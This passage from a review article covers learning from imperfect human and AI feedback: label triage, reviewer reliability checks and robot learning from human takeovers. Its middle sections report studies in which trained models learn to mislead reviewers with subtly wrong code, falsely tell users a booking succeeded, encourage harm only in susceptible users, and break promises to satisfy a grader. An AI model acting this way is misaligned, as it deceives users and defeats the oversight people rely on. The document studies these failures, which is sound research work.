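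*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studies a team of experts who have fixed capacities and don't tire. Its method, DeCCaF, aims to minimize the total cost of errors. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates each expert's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, because assigning them one by one could send every case to the best expert until that person had no time left.

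The test used synthetic bank account applications and nine synthetic fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the total penalty for errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms carried the smallest penalty relative to missed fraud and the software raised fewer alerts, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random.

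Both methods learn from cases with known answers. Fraud is often discovered eventually, but a shop may never find out whether its agent should have asked for a photograph of the kettle.

### Choosing which comparisons people label

Teams that collect preference data can also save reviewers' time by having a language model label most comparisons and sending people only the doubtful ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find the doubtful ones as follows:

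1. A language model labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same answers. Where it strongly agrees with a label, the method keeps the label.
3. Where it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label automatically. People label a batch of the less extreme disagreements.
4. The reward model trains again, with several copies of each human label and without the most doubtful machine labels. The process then returns to step 2.

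On Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy when people supplied 6% of the labels, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. On a set of summaries, having people supply 7% of the labels raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen comparisons helped only slightly.

The method's advantage was smaller in chatbots trained on the labels. On Anthropic's dataset, the chatbot trained on the method's labels beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when people labelled a random selection and 55.7% when they labelled everything. Xu and colleagues attribute the win over full human labelling to removing noisy labels. But another language model judged these comparisons, and it may simply have similar preferences to the model that supplied most of the labels.

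Saving 94% of the labels would also probably save less than 94% of the review time. The human labels came from the existing datasets, so nobody had to work through a queue of only difficult comparisons. Such a queue would probably take longer per item and tire people faster.

A related approach, uncertainty sampling, picks new training examples that the model is unsure about. *CoAct* (2026) describes two common signals: how unpredictable the model's answers to a prompt are, and how sure the model is about which of two answers people will prefer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts with the most unpredictable answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap in reward. The method produced little or no gain over random choice, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some training runs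 of one small model from collapsing. The labels in these tests came from other models, and the largest model trained had 7 billion parameters.

The two results are compatible. In RLTHF, comparisons that nobody checks stay in the training data with whatever errors the language model made, so looking for those errors helps. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, pairs the method didn't pick were never used, and a random selection was already varied enough to learn from.

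### Errors made with confidence

If people review only the labels an automatic grader is unsure about, its confident mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose the grader labels 1,000 refunds, gets 100 wrong and is highly confident in 30 of the wrong labels. Correcting every error among the low-confidence labels would still leave those 30. A confidence threshold can't catch such high-confidence errors, so *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports what share of each grader's errors they make up.

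In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two language models matched merchants to records, and the cases they did not settle went into a review set of 367. In 46 other cases, both models wrongly answered "no match" and the labels were accepted, so checking the entire review set would not have found these errors.

Adding more models may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one grading model made with high confidence. The combined verdict of three other language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

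Confidence thresholds can also fail when a team applies them to new data. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent a small model's uncertain cases to a stronger model, which gave results 1.5 to 5 points better than sending the same number at random. On one benchmark, though, a threshold set on 78 easier examples sent too few cases to the stronger model and left accuracy 17 points below that model's. The paper recommends setting the threshold on a few hundred labelled examples of the actual task.

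People therefore need to check some confident labels too. In RLTHF, they check a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, which can show that the language model has misunderstood the task but can't find a small cluster of errors. A larger random sample would give a better estimate of the remaining errors, provided the team weights the sampled labels to account for their lower chance of review.

### Checking the reviewers

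All these methods require knowing how reliable the reviewers are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewers become less reliable as they use agents. Agents produce more than anyone can follow, so people skim and approve, and over time they lose the skills to spot mistakes. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which makes careful review even less likely. This is a position paper with no experiments, and it presents this feedback loop as a possibility.

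Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Measuring reviewers during their normal work would help settle whether they adapt. The paper proposes several ways to do this, and others follow from the studies above.

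| Measure | Sign of a problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The reviewer approves an action that the team knows is wrong | Anthropic tested one per person in an experiment; routine use is a proposal |
| Blind second review | Someone who can't see the first verdict finds errors that the first reviewer missed | Mitchell and colleagues propose second reviews, though not specifically blind ones |
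| Review time against complexity | Long or risky traces take no longer than simple ones | Proposed for agents; total time was a poor guide to accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment |
| Requests for more information | The reviewer stops asking questions when the stakes rise | New proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Random cases for every reviewer | One reviewer does worse than others on a comparable mix of cases | Alves and colleagues propose it but did not test it |
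| Later relabelling without a deadline | Rested reviewers reverse more late decisions than early ones | Mitchell and colleagues propose audits of past decisions; a timed comparison is untested |

Planted errors measure detection directly, but a team needs many of them. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 92%. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 60% over a shift, the team would need about 80 planted errors early in shifts and another 80 late in shifts. If one item in 50 is planted, that takes 8,000 reviews, so the method suits whole teams better than individuals. Approving a planted action must have no real effect, and the team has to keep planted items out of the training data.

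The planted errors should resemble the ones that people miss. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. A planted error that makes the tests fail would not reveal this habit.

A blind second review lets a team estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 real errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common, so that together they find 36. The first found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the two miss errors independently, there are about 30/0.75 = 40 errors in total, and neither reviewer found about 4 of them. If both relied on the same misleading summary, the true number is higher.

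Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because people also get faster with practice. Reviewers can easily fake it by leaving a trace open. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure may stop working once it becomes a target, and that employers could use it for surveillance.

Relabelling cases later requires a comparison group, because people change their minds even when they are rested. Suppose reviewers who have no deadline and can't see the original verdicts reverse 10% of approvals made at the start of shifts and 18% of those made at the end. Fatigue or haste could then explain the extra 8 percentage points, as long as similar cases arrived at both times.

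## Training experiments: what models learn from flawed feedback

A reviewer who wrongly approves one program lets one bug through. If developers train a model on thousands of such approvals, it may learn to write the kind of bug that reviewers miss. Two studies in 2024 tested for this by training models on imperfect judgements and then measuring the quality of their work separately.

### Programs that look right

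Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. The training reward was based on only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

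Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

In a second task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Here the reward came from a reward model. One version was trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments, and another on public votes on chatbot answers. Thirty-five people judged the results, with three minutes per question.

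| | Programs | Questions, reward learned from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward learned from chatbot votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +14.3 points | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers found them hard to read and relied on running tests. Some of these programs passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from after training (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness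 itself, the model became more accurate and its mistakes fooled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not the training method.

### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the question-answering results. They reran the original code and found that the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The software had cut each passage to 482 tokens (word fragments), roughly a tenth of its length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but had little chance of making the answers more accurate.

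Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They reran only the version with the reward learned from chatbot votes, and did not repeat the human study.

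The programming result is better supported. The software also cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense code, but the critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included in the same post, the original team argues that a reward model without the passage is realistic because people in a hurry can't check a long source either. Their paper didn't mention that the passage was missing, and a developer who noticed this could fix it. Still, a company would create much the same conditions if it trained an agent on verdicts from reviewers who see only its final message.

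### Targeting the users who can be fooled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll (one of the critics above) and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from users instead of reviewers. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO, the method that learns from single verdicts. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

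One of the four tasks resembles the work of a refund agent. The model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip.

In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users were susceptible, meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This still happened when the background information didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

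A team that watches the average approval rate could easily miss such behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and good advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 60% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 5% of ordinary users and 95% of susceptible ones. Giving harmful encouragement to everyone would cut average approval from 79.6% to 6.8%, but giving it only to susceptible users would raise the average slightly, to 80.3%. Approval in the affected conversations would rise by 35 points, and the model learns from each conversation separately. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

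Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in examples from safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the filtered model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics tasks, the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

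The main objection is that no real users took part. The researchers decided what susceptible users would reward, and concede that one of the four tasks was unrealistic. They reply that the result matters if a small share of real users behave this way. That seems likely, but those users would have to give enough feedback for a model to learn the pattern, and most users of real products never rate anything. Some users may also deliberately give false feedback to change what a model learns. Model size is a weaker objection, because the same behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are small by current standards.

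### Random and systematic error

The booking task shows why the type of error matters more than the amount. Suppose the model can reply "the booking failed", which is true, or "you're booked", which is false. Before training, it gives the false reply 10% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the true reply is better by 1.

Now compare two sources of feedback. Reviewers who can see the tool's error prefer the true reply, but a slip reverses 20% of their choices at random. Users who can't see the error prefer the false reply by 1. The random slips shrink the reviewers' apparent preference for the true reply from 1 to 0.57, while the users' preference points the wrong way. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty β then gives the share of false replies after training:

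| Penalty β | Reviewers with random slips | Users who can't see the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Training harder on the reward makes the model more honest when reviewers' errors are random, but more dishonest when the reward comes from the users' ratings. Random error mainly increases the number of labels a team needs. If 20% of choices are reversed, the difference in how often reviewers pick each reply shrinks to 60% of its true size, so the team needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to measure it equally well. The users' error isn't random, so more ratings from them wouldn't correct it.

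Many real mistakes fall between these cases. If fatigue mostly causes a reviewer to miss subtle bugs, the model can learn that subtle bugs aren't penalized, even though the reviewer's errors may seem random.

### Feedback from chat logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They used GPT-4o-mini to find follow-up messages that praised or criticised the previous answer. In a check against fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages the model flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback.

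The simplest way to use these messages is to train a model towards answers that users praised and away from those they criticised. This barely changed the Vicuna model's score on a set of short questions, and lowered its score on longer, more complex requests. Mistral, a weaker model, improved on the short questions when trained on either collection, and improved substantially on the longer requests when trained on WildChat.

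Liu and colleagues also tried using what the complaints said. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had criticised, either from the original request alone or with the complaint in view, and the smaller models learned to imitate the new answers. GPT-4 then scored the trained models. (Higher is better, and the two tests use different scales.)

| Model and source of conversations | Short questions, without complaint | Short questions, with complaint | Long requests, without complaint | Long requests, with complaint |
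|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions in three of four cases and hurt on long requests in all four. One possible reason is that in many complaints, users ask for something they hadn't mentioned before, such as a label on a chart. A model that learns to guess unstated wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

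Praise can also mislead. In LMSYS chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues found many cases where users praised the chatbot to encourage it to help with harmful tasks. Conversely, users may complain about justified refusals. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on real conversations, adds a step to recognise such refusals and finds that this helps.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results by using follow-up messages to assess each word of an answer. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the original request together with the complaint, then calculates how likely each word of its original answer would now be. The extra words become less likely, so training discourages them without discouraging the "YES", whereas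 a thumbs-down on the whole answer would count against every word.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The model's scores rose on all five main tests, including the mathematics and coding test (from 14.0 to 15.5). When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the same model improved slightly on general chat and following instructions, but its mathematics and coding score fell to 13.4. A smaller model trained on the selected conversations improved a lot on general chat (from 37.9 to 46.1) but got worse at mathematics and coding (from 9.0 to 7.8).

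When a follow-up message was unrelated to the answer, the calculated probabilities barely changed, so the model learned almost nothing from it. This should protect against one common kind of random error, but not against users who sincerely ask for the wrong thing. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that such users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Learning from polite customers

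The models in these experiments trained on a fixed set of conversations. An agent that keeps learning on the job trains on its own attempts, so what it learns affects its future training data. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with small models over periods of two weeks to a year. In most of the 127 runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Regular exams on separate shopping tasks measured the model's true skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and it started at about 13.

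| Judge | Average score on day 14 | Later average |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 62–64 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 15–23 | 5 after a year |
| Separate model that scores the user's reaction | 23 | Not tested |
| Separate model that first checks for a clear verdict | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

The judge that scored only the customer's reaction often gave high scores to failed conversations when the customer was polite. In one case, it gave the top score to a conversation in which the agent bought nothing and the customer thanked it warmly for trying, then left. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after the first night, having trained on one to three such conversations.

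Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the message contains a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70%). Four of five runs with this judge stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks but then declined, although few of their lessons were failures. They were learning from only about two conversations a day. Kongsilp suggests limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day to test whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

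Reading customers' reactions more accurately didn't help when customers couldn't see the result. In a customer-service simulation, the outcome was recorded in a database customers couldn't access, so they sincerely thanked the agent after failures, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. In runs that learned only from true successes, it also fell, to 13%, perhaps because most of their lessons came from one type of task. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

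Across 97 of the shop runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. In 20 runs, a separate model read the reactions. Seven of these runs learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended with scores of 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

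The shop exaggerates how fragile learning is. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase, so a few lessons that taught leaving without buying could undo it. Kongsilp also wrote the simulated shop users, and the final judge's instructions included an example very similar to the message that had fooled the previous judge. Larger models with real customers might be less sensitive to a few bad lessons.

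### Siding with the grader

A model could learn each flaw in its feedback separately, or it could learn a more general habit of working out what its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for the general habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training.

They made two copies of each version. One copy trained on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other trained on documents in which the reverse was true. They then gave both copies a coding task that required promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let them finish.

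| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both late copies usually did what they believed the grader wanted, even though they had read that leadership wanted the opposite. A separate test, in which the model could falsify records, showed the same pattern.

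The researchers also used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained this way shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

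The grader in these documents was an automatic program, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to side with human reviewers. The percentages also don't describe the released o3, which had further training. But the method addresses a problem that reviewers can't solve by watching an agent's behaviour. If a shop's reviewers reward honesty, an agent that values honesty and one that wants approval will behave the same way under review, but the second may behave differently once it concludes that nobody is checking.

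### What other remedies could fix

Some training losses correct for random mistakes. If a share ε of the choices is reversed at random, and g is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, a corrected Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,[-\log\sigma(g)] - \varepsilon\,[-\log\sigma(-g)]}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average, this equals the loss that error-free labels would have given. In the booking example with ε = 0.2, it restores the reviewers' preference for the true reply from 0.57 to 1. But if a team applies the same correction to labels from users who can't see the error, it strengthens their preference for the false reply from 1 to 2.04, because the correction treats some of the minority's choices of the true reply as mistakes.

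Another approach is to train several reward models on different samples of the labels and use the lowest of their scores. This can discourage unusual answers that the models score differently. It wouldn't help with the false booking message, since all the reward models would learn from users who prefer it. None of the training experiments above tested a corrected loss or a group of reward models, so these are predictions from the mathematics.

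AI help could reduce reviewers' systematic errors by showing them what they missed. For example, extra tests written by a model might expose faults in programs that pass a reviewer's own few tests. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help, including model-written tests, criticism and debate, hadn't checked whether it works on subtle, misleading errors. The help can also introduce new errors, as when crowdworkers adopted GPT-4's suggested tags.

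Wen and colleagues tested one automatic detector, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. An earlier version had spotted flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than guessing on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own experiment.

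## Robot studies: learning from human takeovers

Robotics has the longest record of training on live oversight. A person watches a robot arm or a car, takes the controls when something seems to be going wrong, then hands them back. Researchers have treated a takeover as a demonstration of the right action, as negative feedback on what the robot had just done, or as evidence of what the person expected to happen next.

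### Why copying demonstrations fails

The simplest way to train a robot is behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to imitate recordings of an expert. Suppose a cloned policy makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in situations the expert encountered, and a task takes 100 steps. If the robot recovered immediately from every mistake, it would average 0.1 mistakes per task. But a mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow. If it then makes a mistake at every remaining step, the average is about 5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

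Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra loss from the robot's mistakes grows only in proportion to the task's length. This guarantee holds only if the policy can imitate the expert well in the situations the robot reaches, and the expert could recover from the robot's mistakes within a few steps. If one slip ruins the rest of the task, as when a robot drops a glass, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

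### The takeover as a demonstration

DAgger can require a person to steer while the policy is driving, so the car doesn't respond to the wheel. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people steer badly without this response, and that switching control back and forth feels like a lag and makes them overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the person takes over when the car seems unsafe, keeps sole control until the car is safe again, then hands control back to the policy. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

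Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are too small to show a difference between the human-gated method and DAgger.

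The takeovers also helped show where the policy was unsafe. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the driver took over. They used the later records to set a disagreement threshold. In simulation, the trained policy crashed 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it.

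This interpretation of a takeover assumes that the person acts well and in time. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit tasks where people can't quickly recognise danger and react.

### A blocker trained on vetoes

An earlier project used only people's vetoes. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. The agent received a penalty for each blocked move. A classifier called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and replaced the person, with the games running at full speed.

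The blocker prevented every catastrophe in two games where the catastrophes were simple. In the third game, Road Runner, an early blocker let through 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 labelled frames, and the retrained blocker let through 0.0001 deaths per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also calculated the cost of the labels. For the game Pong, they needed 120 examples of catastrophic moves. The agent attempted one such move in every 166 observations, and the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, so

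$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Once the agent had learned to avoid these moves, it attempted one about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days, so oversight data takes longer to collect as the agent improves. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) tried to get more from each label by having people oversee an agent that learns a model of its environment. With 500 to 2,000 overseen steps, the blockers trained this way were on average 20% more accurate than those trained on an ordinary agent's moves.

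### The takeover as a penalty

It is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid getting so close. Their method ignores the quality of the correction and learns from the decision to intervene:

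1. Run the policy while a person watches. The person can take over for a few steps at any time.
2. Give a reward of −1 to the robot's last step before each takeover, and 0 to every other step.
3. Train the policy on all the steps with reinforcement learning, then go back to step 1.

The method needs no score for the task itself. It does need people to intervene more often after bad actions than after good ones.

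In simulations, Luo and colleagues separated the overseer's judgement about when to intervene from their skill at correcting the robot. The overseer usually intervened when their own action had a clearly higher estimated value than the robot's, but their corrections came from policies that ranged from expert to very poor. The table shows average scores across these skill levels, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

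| Task | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | Human-gated DAgger | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 | 54 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 | 44 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 | 65 |

The timing of takeovers mattered a great deal in the pen task, where RLIF with random takeovers did worse than cloning. It mattered less in the hopping task, so something else must explain much of RLIF's success there. The comparison with DAgger is also somewhat uneven, because only RLIF's overseer used a value estimate to identify bad actions. DAgger's overseer intervened when their action differed from the robot's by a set amount.

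Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in every test after six rounds and 20 minutes. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time. On short tasks with an attentive operator, the timing of human takeovers evidently gave the robot enough information to learn.

### The takeover as a clue

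People often intervene because of what they think is about to happen. Someone who sees a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar will probably stop it, but may let it continue if the jar is plastic. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turn this into a formula. Let G be how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, and let c be the effort of intervening. Then

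$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi(G - c),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The full model averages over the actions the person might take. If G is 2 and intervening is effortless (c = 0), the person takes over 98% of the time. If c is 3, they do so only 16% of the time.

MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also serves as a model of how the person would act. The other models what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person took over, and adjusts the policy to imitate what the person then did. It also uses steps without a takeover, because they suggest that the robot's expected action was good enough. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

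MILE did best or tied for best in four simulated tasks with 15 episodes of data each. However, the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. On a real robot arm, it learned to put a block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts, while other imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten participants, it also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

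The participants had watched the robot three times before they started, so they had some idea of what it would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations of the robot are accurate, and acknowledge that wrong expectations could affect the results. Their formula also uses only the current situation, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

### What people actually do

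*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested these assumptions by recording eight people as they supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks. People controlled the arms for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers rated the steps using policies and value estimates they had trained separately for each task.

Takeovers followed steps in which the robot had stopped making progress, though its actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. In new data, a rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of takeover steps, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. Neither rule comes close to fully explaining human behaviour, since only 18% of the steps that the progress rule flagged were real takeovers.

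The corrections were also poor. After a typical human correction, the robot needed 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as it did after the best action. For actions in ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.9. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from the goal than before. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

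People often corrected the robot towards a different technique from the one it eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The value estimates came from policies that favoured particular techniques, so they may be too low for a good alternative. Takeovers also tend to begin in awkward positions, which makes them hard to compare with demonstrations. Still, a robot that imitates every correction may mix two incompatible techniques.

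Teegavarapu and colleagues treat human corrections as suggestions. Their method, Q-OIL, rewards the robot for completing the task and adds a small bonus for the steps under human control. This encourages the robot to try what people did, but it can still abandon those actions. When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did best, human-gated DAgger made some progress, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never succeeded.

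Takeovers are even messier on humanoid robots, where the operator controls a whole body and two hands. *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG and three universities, reports that even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hands back while they adjust to the robot's position. A policy trained with human-gated DAgger copied these movements and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

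ROVE divides each episode into the robot's attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It places a large penalty at the end of the adjustment, so that hesitant movements count as part of the failure. It then uses a learned value estimate to select the stretches of action that made the most progress, whether a person or the robot performed them. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

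### Late reactions

Suppose a robot arm grips a peg crookedly at step 10, and the operator takes over when the peg jams at step 15. RLIF penalizes step 14, although the robot did nothing wrong there.

Reinforcement learning can trace a takeover to an earlier mistake if it has enough data. Suppose a robot inserting a peg into a hole grips the peg crookedly at step 10, and by step 14 every available action leads to a takeover, which carries a penalty of −1. The penalty doesn't help the robot choose an action at step 14, but a straight grip at step 10 would have avoided it. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, the crooked grip is still worth −0.96. The robot can therefore learn to grip the peg properly, but only if it has tried both grips and its camera images show the difference. With few attempts, it may just learn to keep away from the hole. A classifier that labels the last action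 before each takeover as bad can't connect the takeover to the grip.

ROVE offers some evidence on where to put the penalty. When the researchers moved it from the end of the operator's adjustment to the start of the takeover, success at erasing the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the difference is only three successes and could easily be due to chance.

### When nobody intervenes

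A person who leaves the robot alone may approve of what it is doing, may be looking elsewhere, or may have noticed a problem too late to react. MILE accounts for people who decide that intervening isn't worth the effort, but it treats that effort as constant. If an operator looks away for a minute, the model will count that minute as approval. As with selective labels, the robot learns from data that depends on something unrecorded, in this case whether the operator was paying attention.

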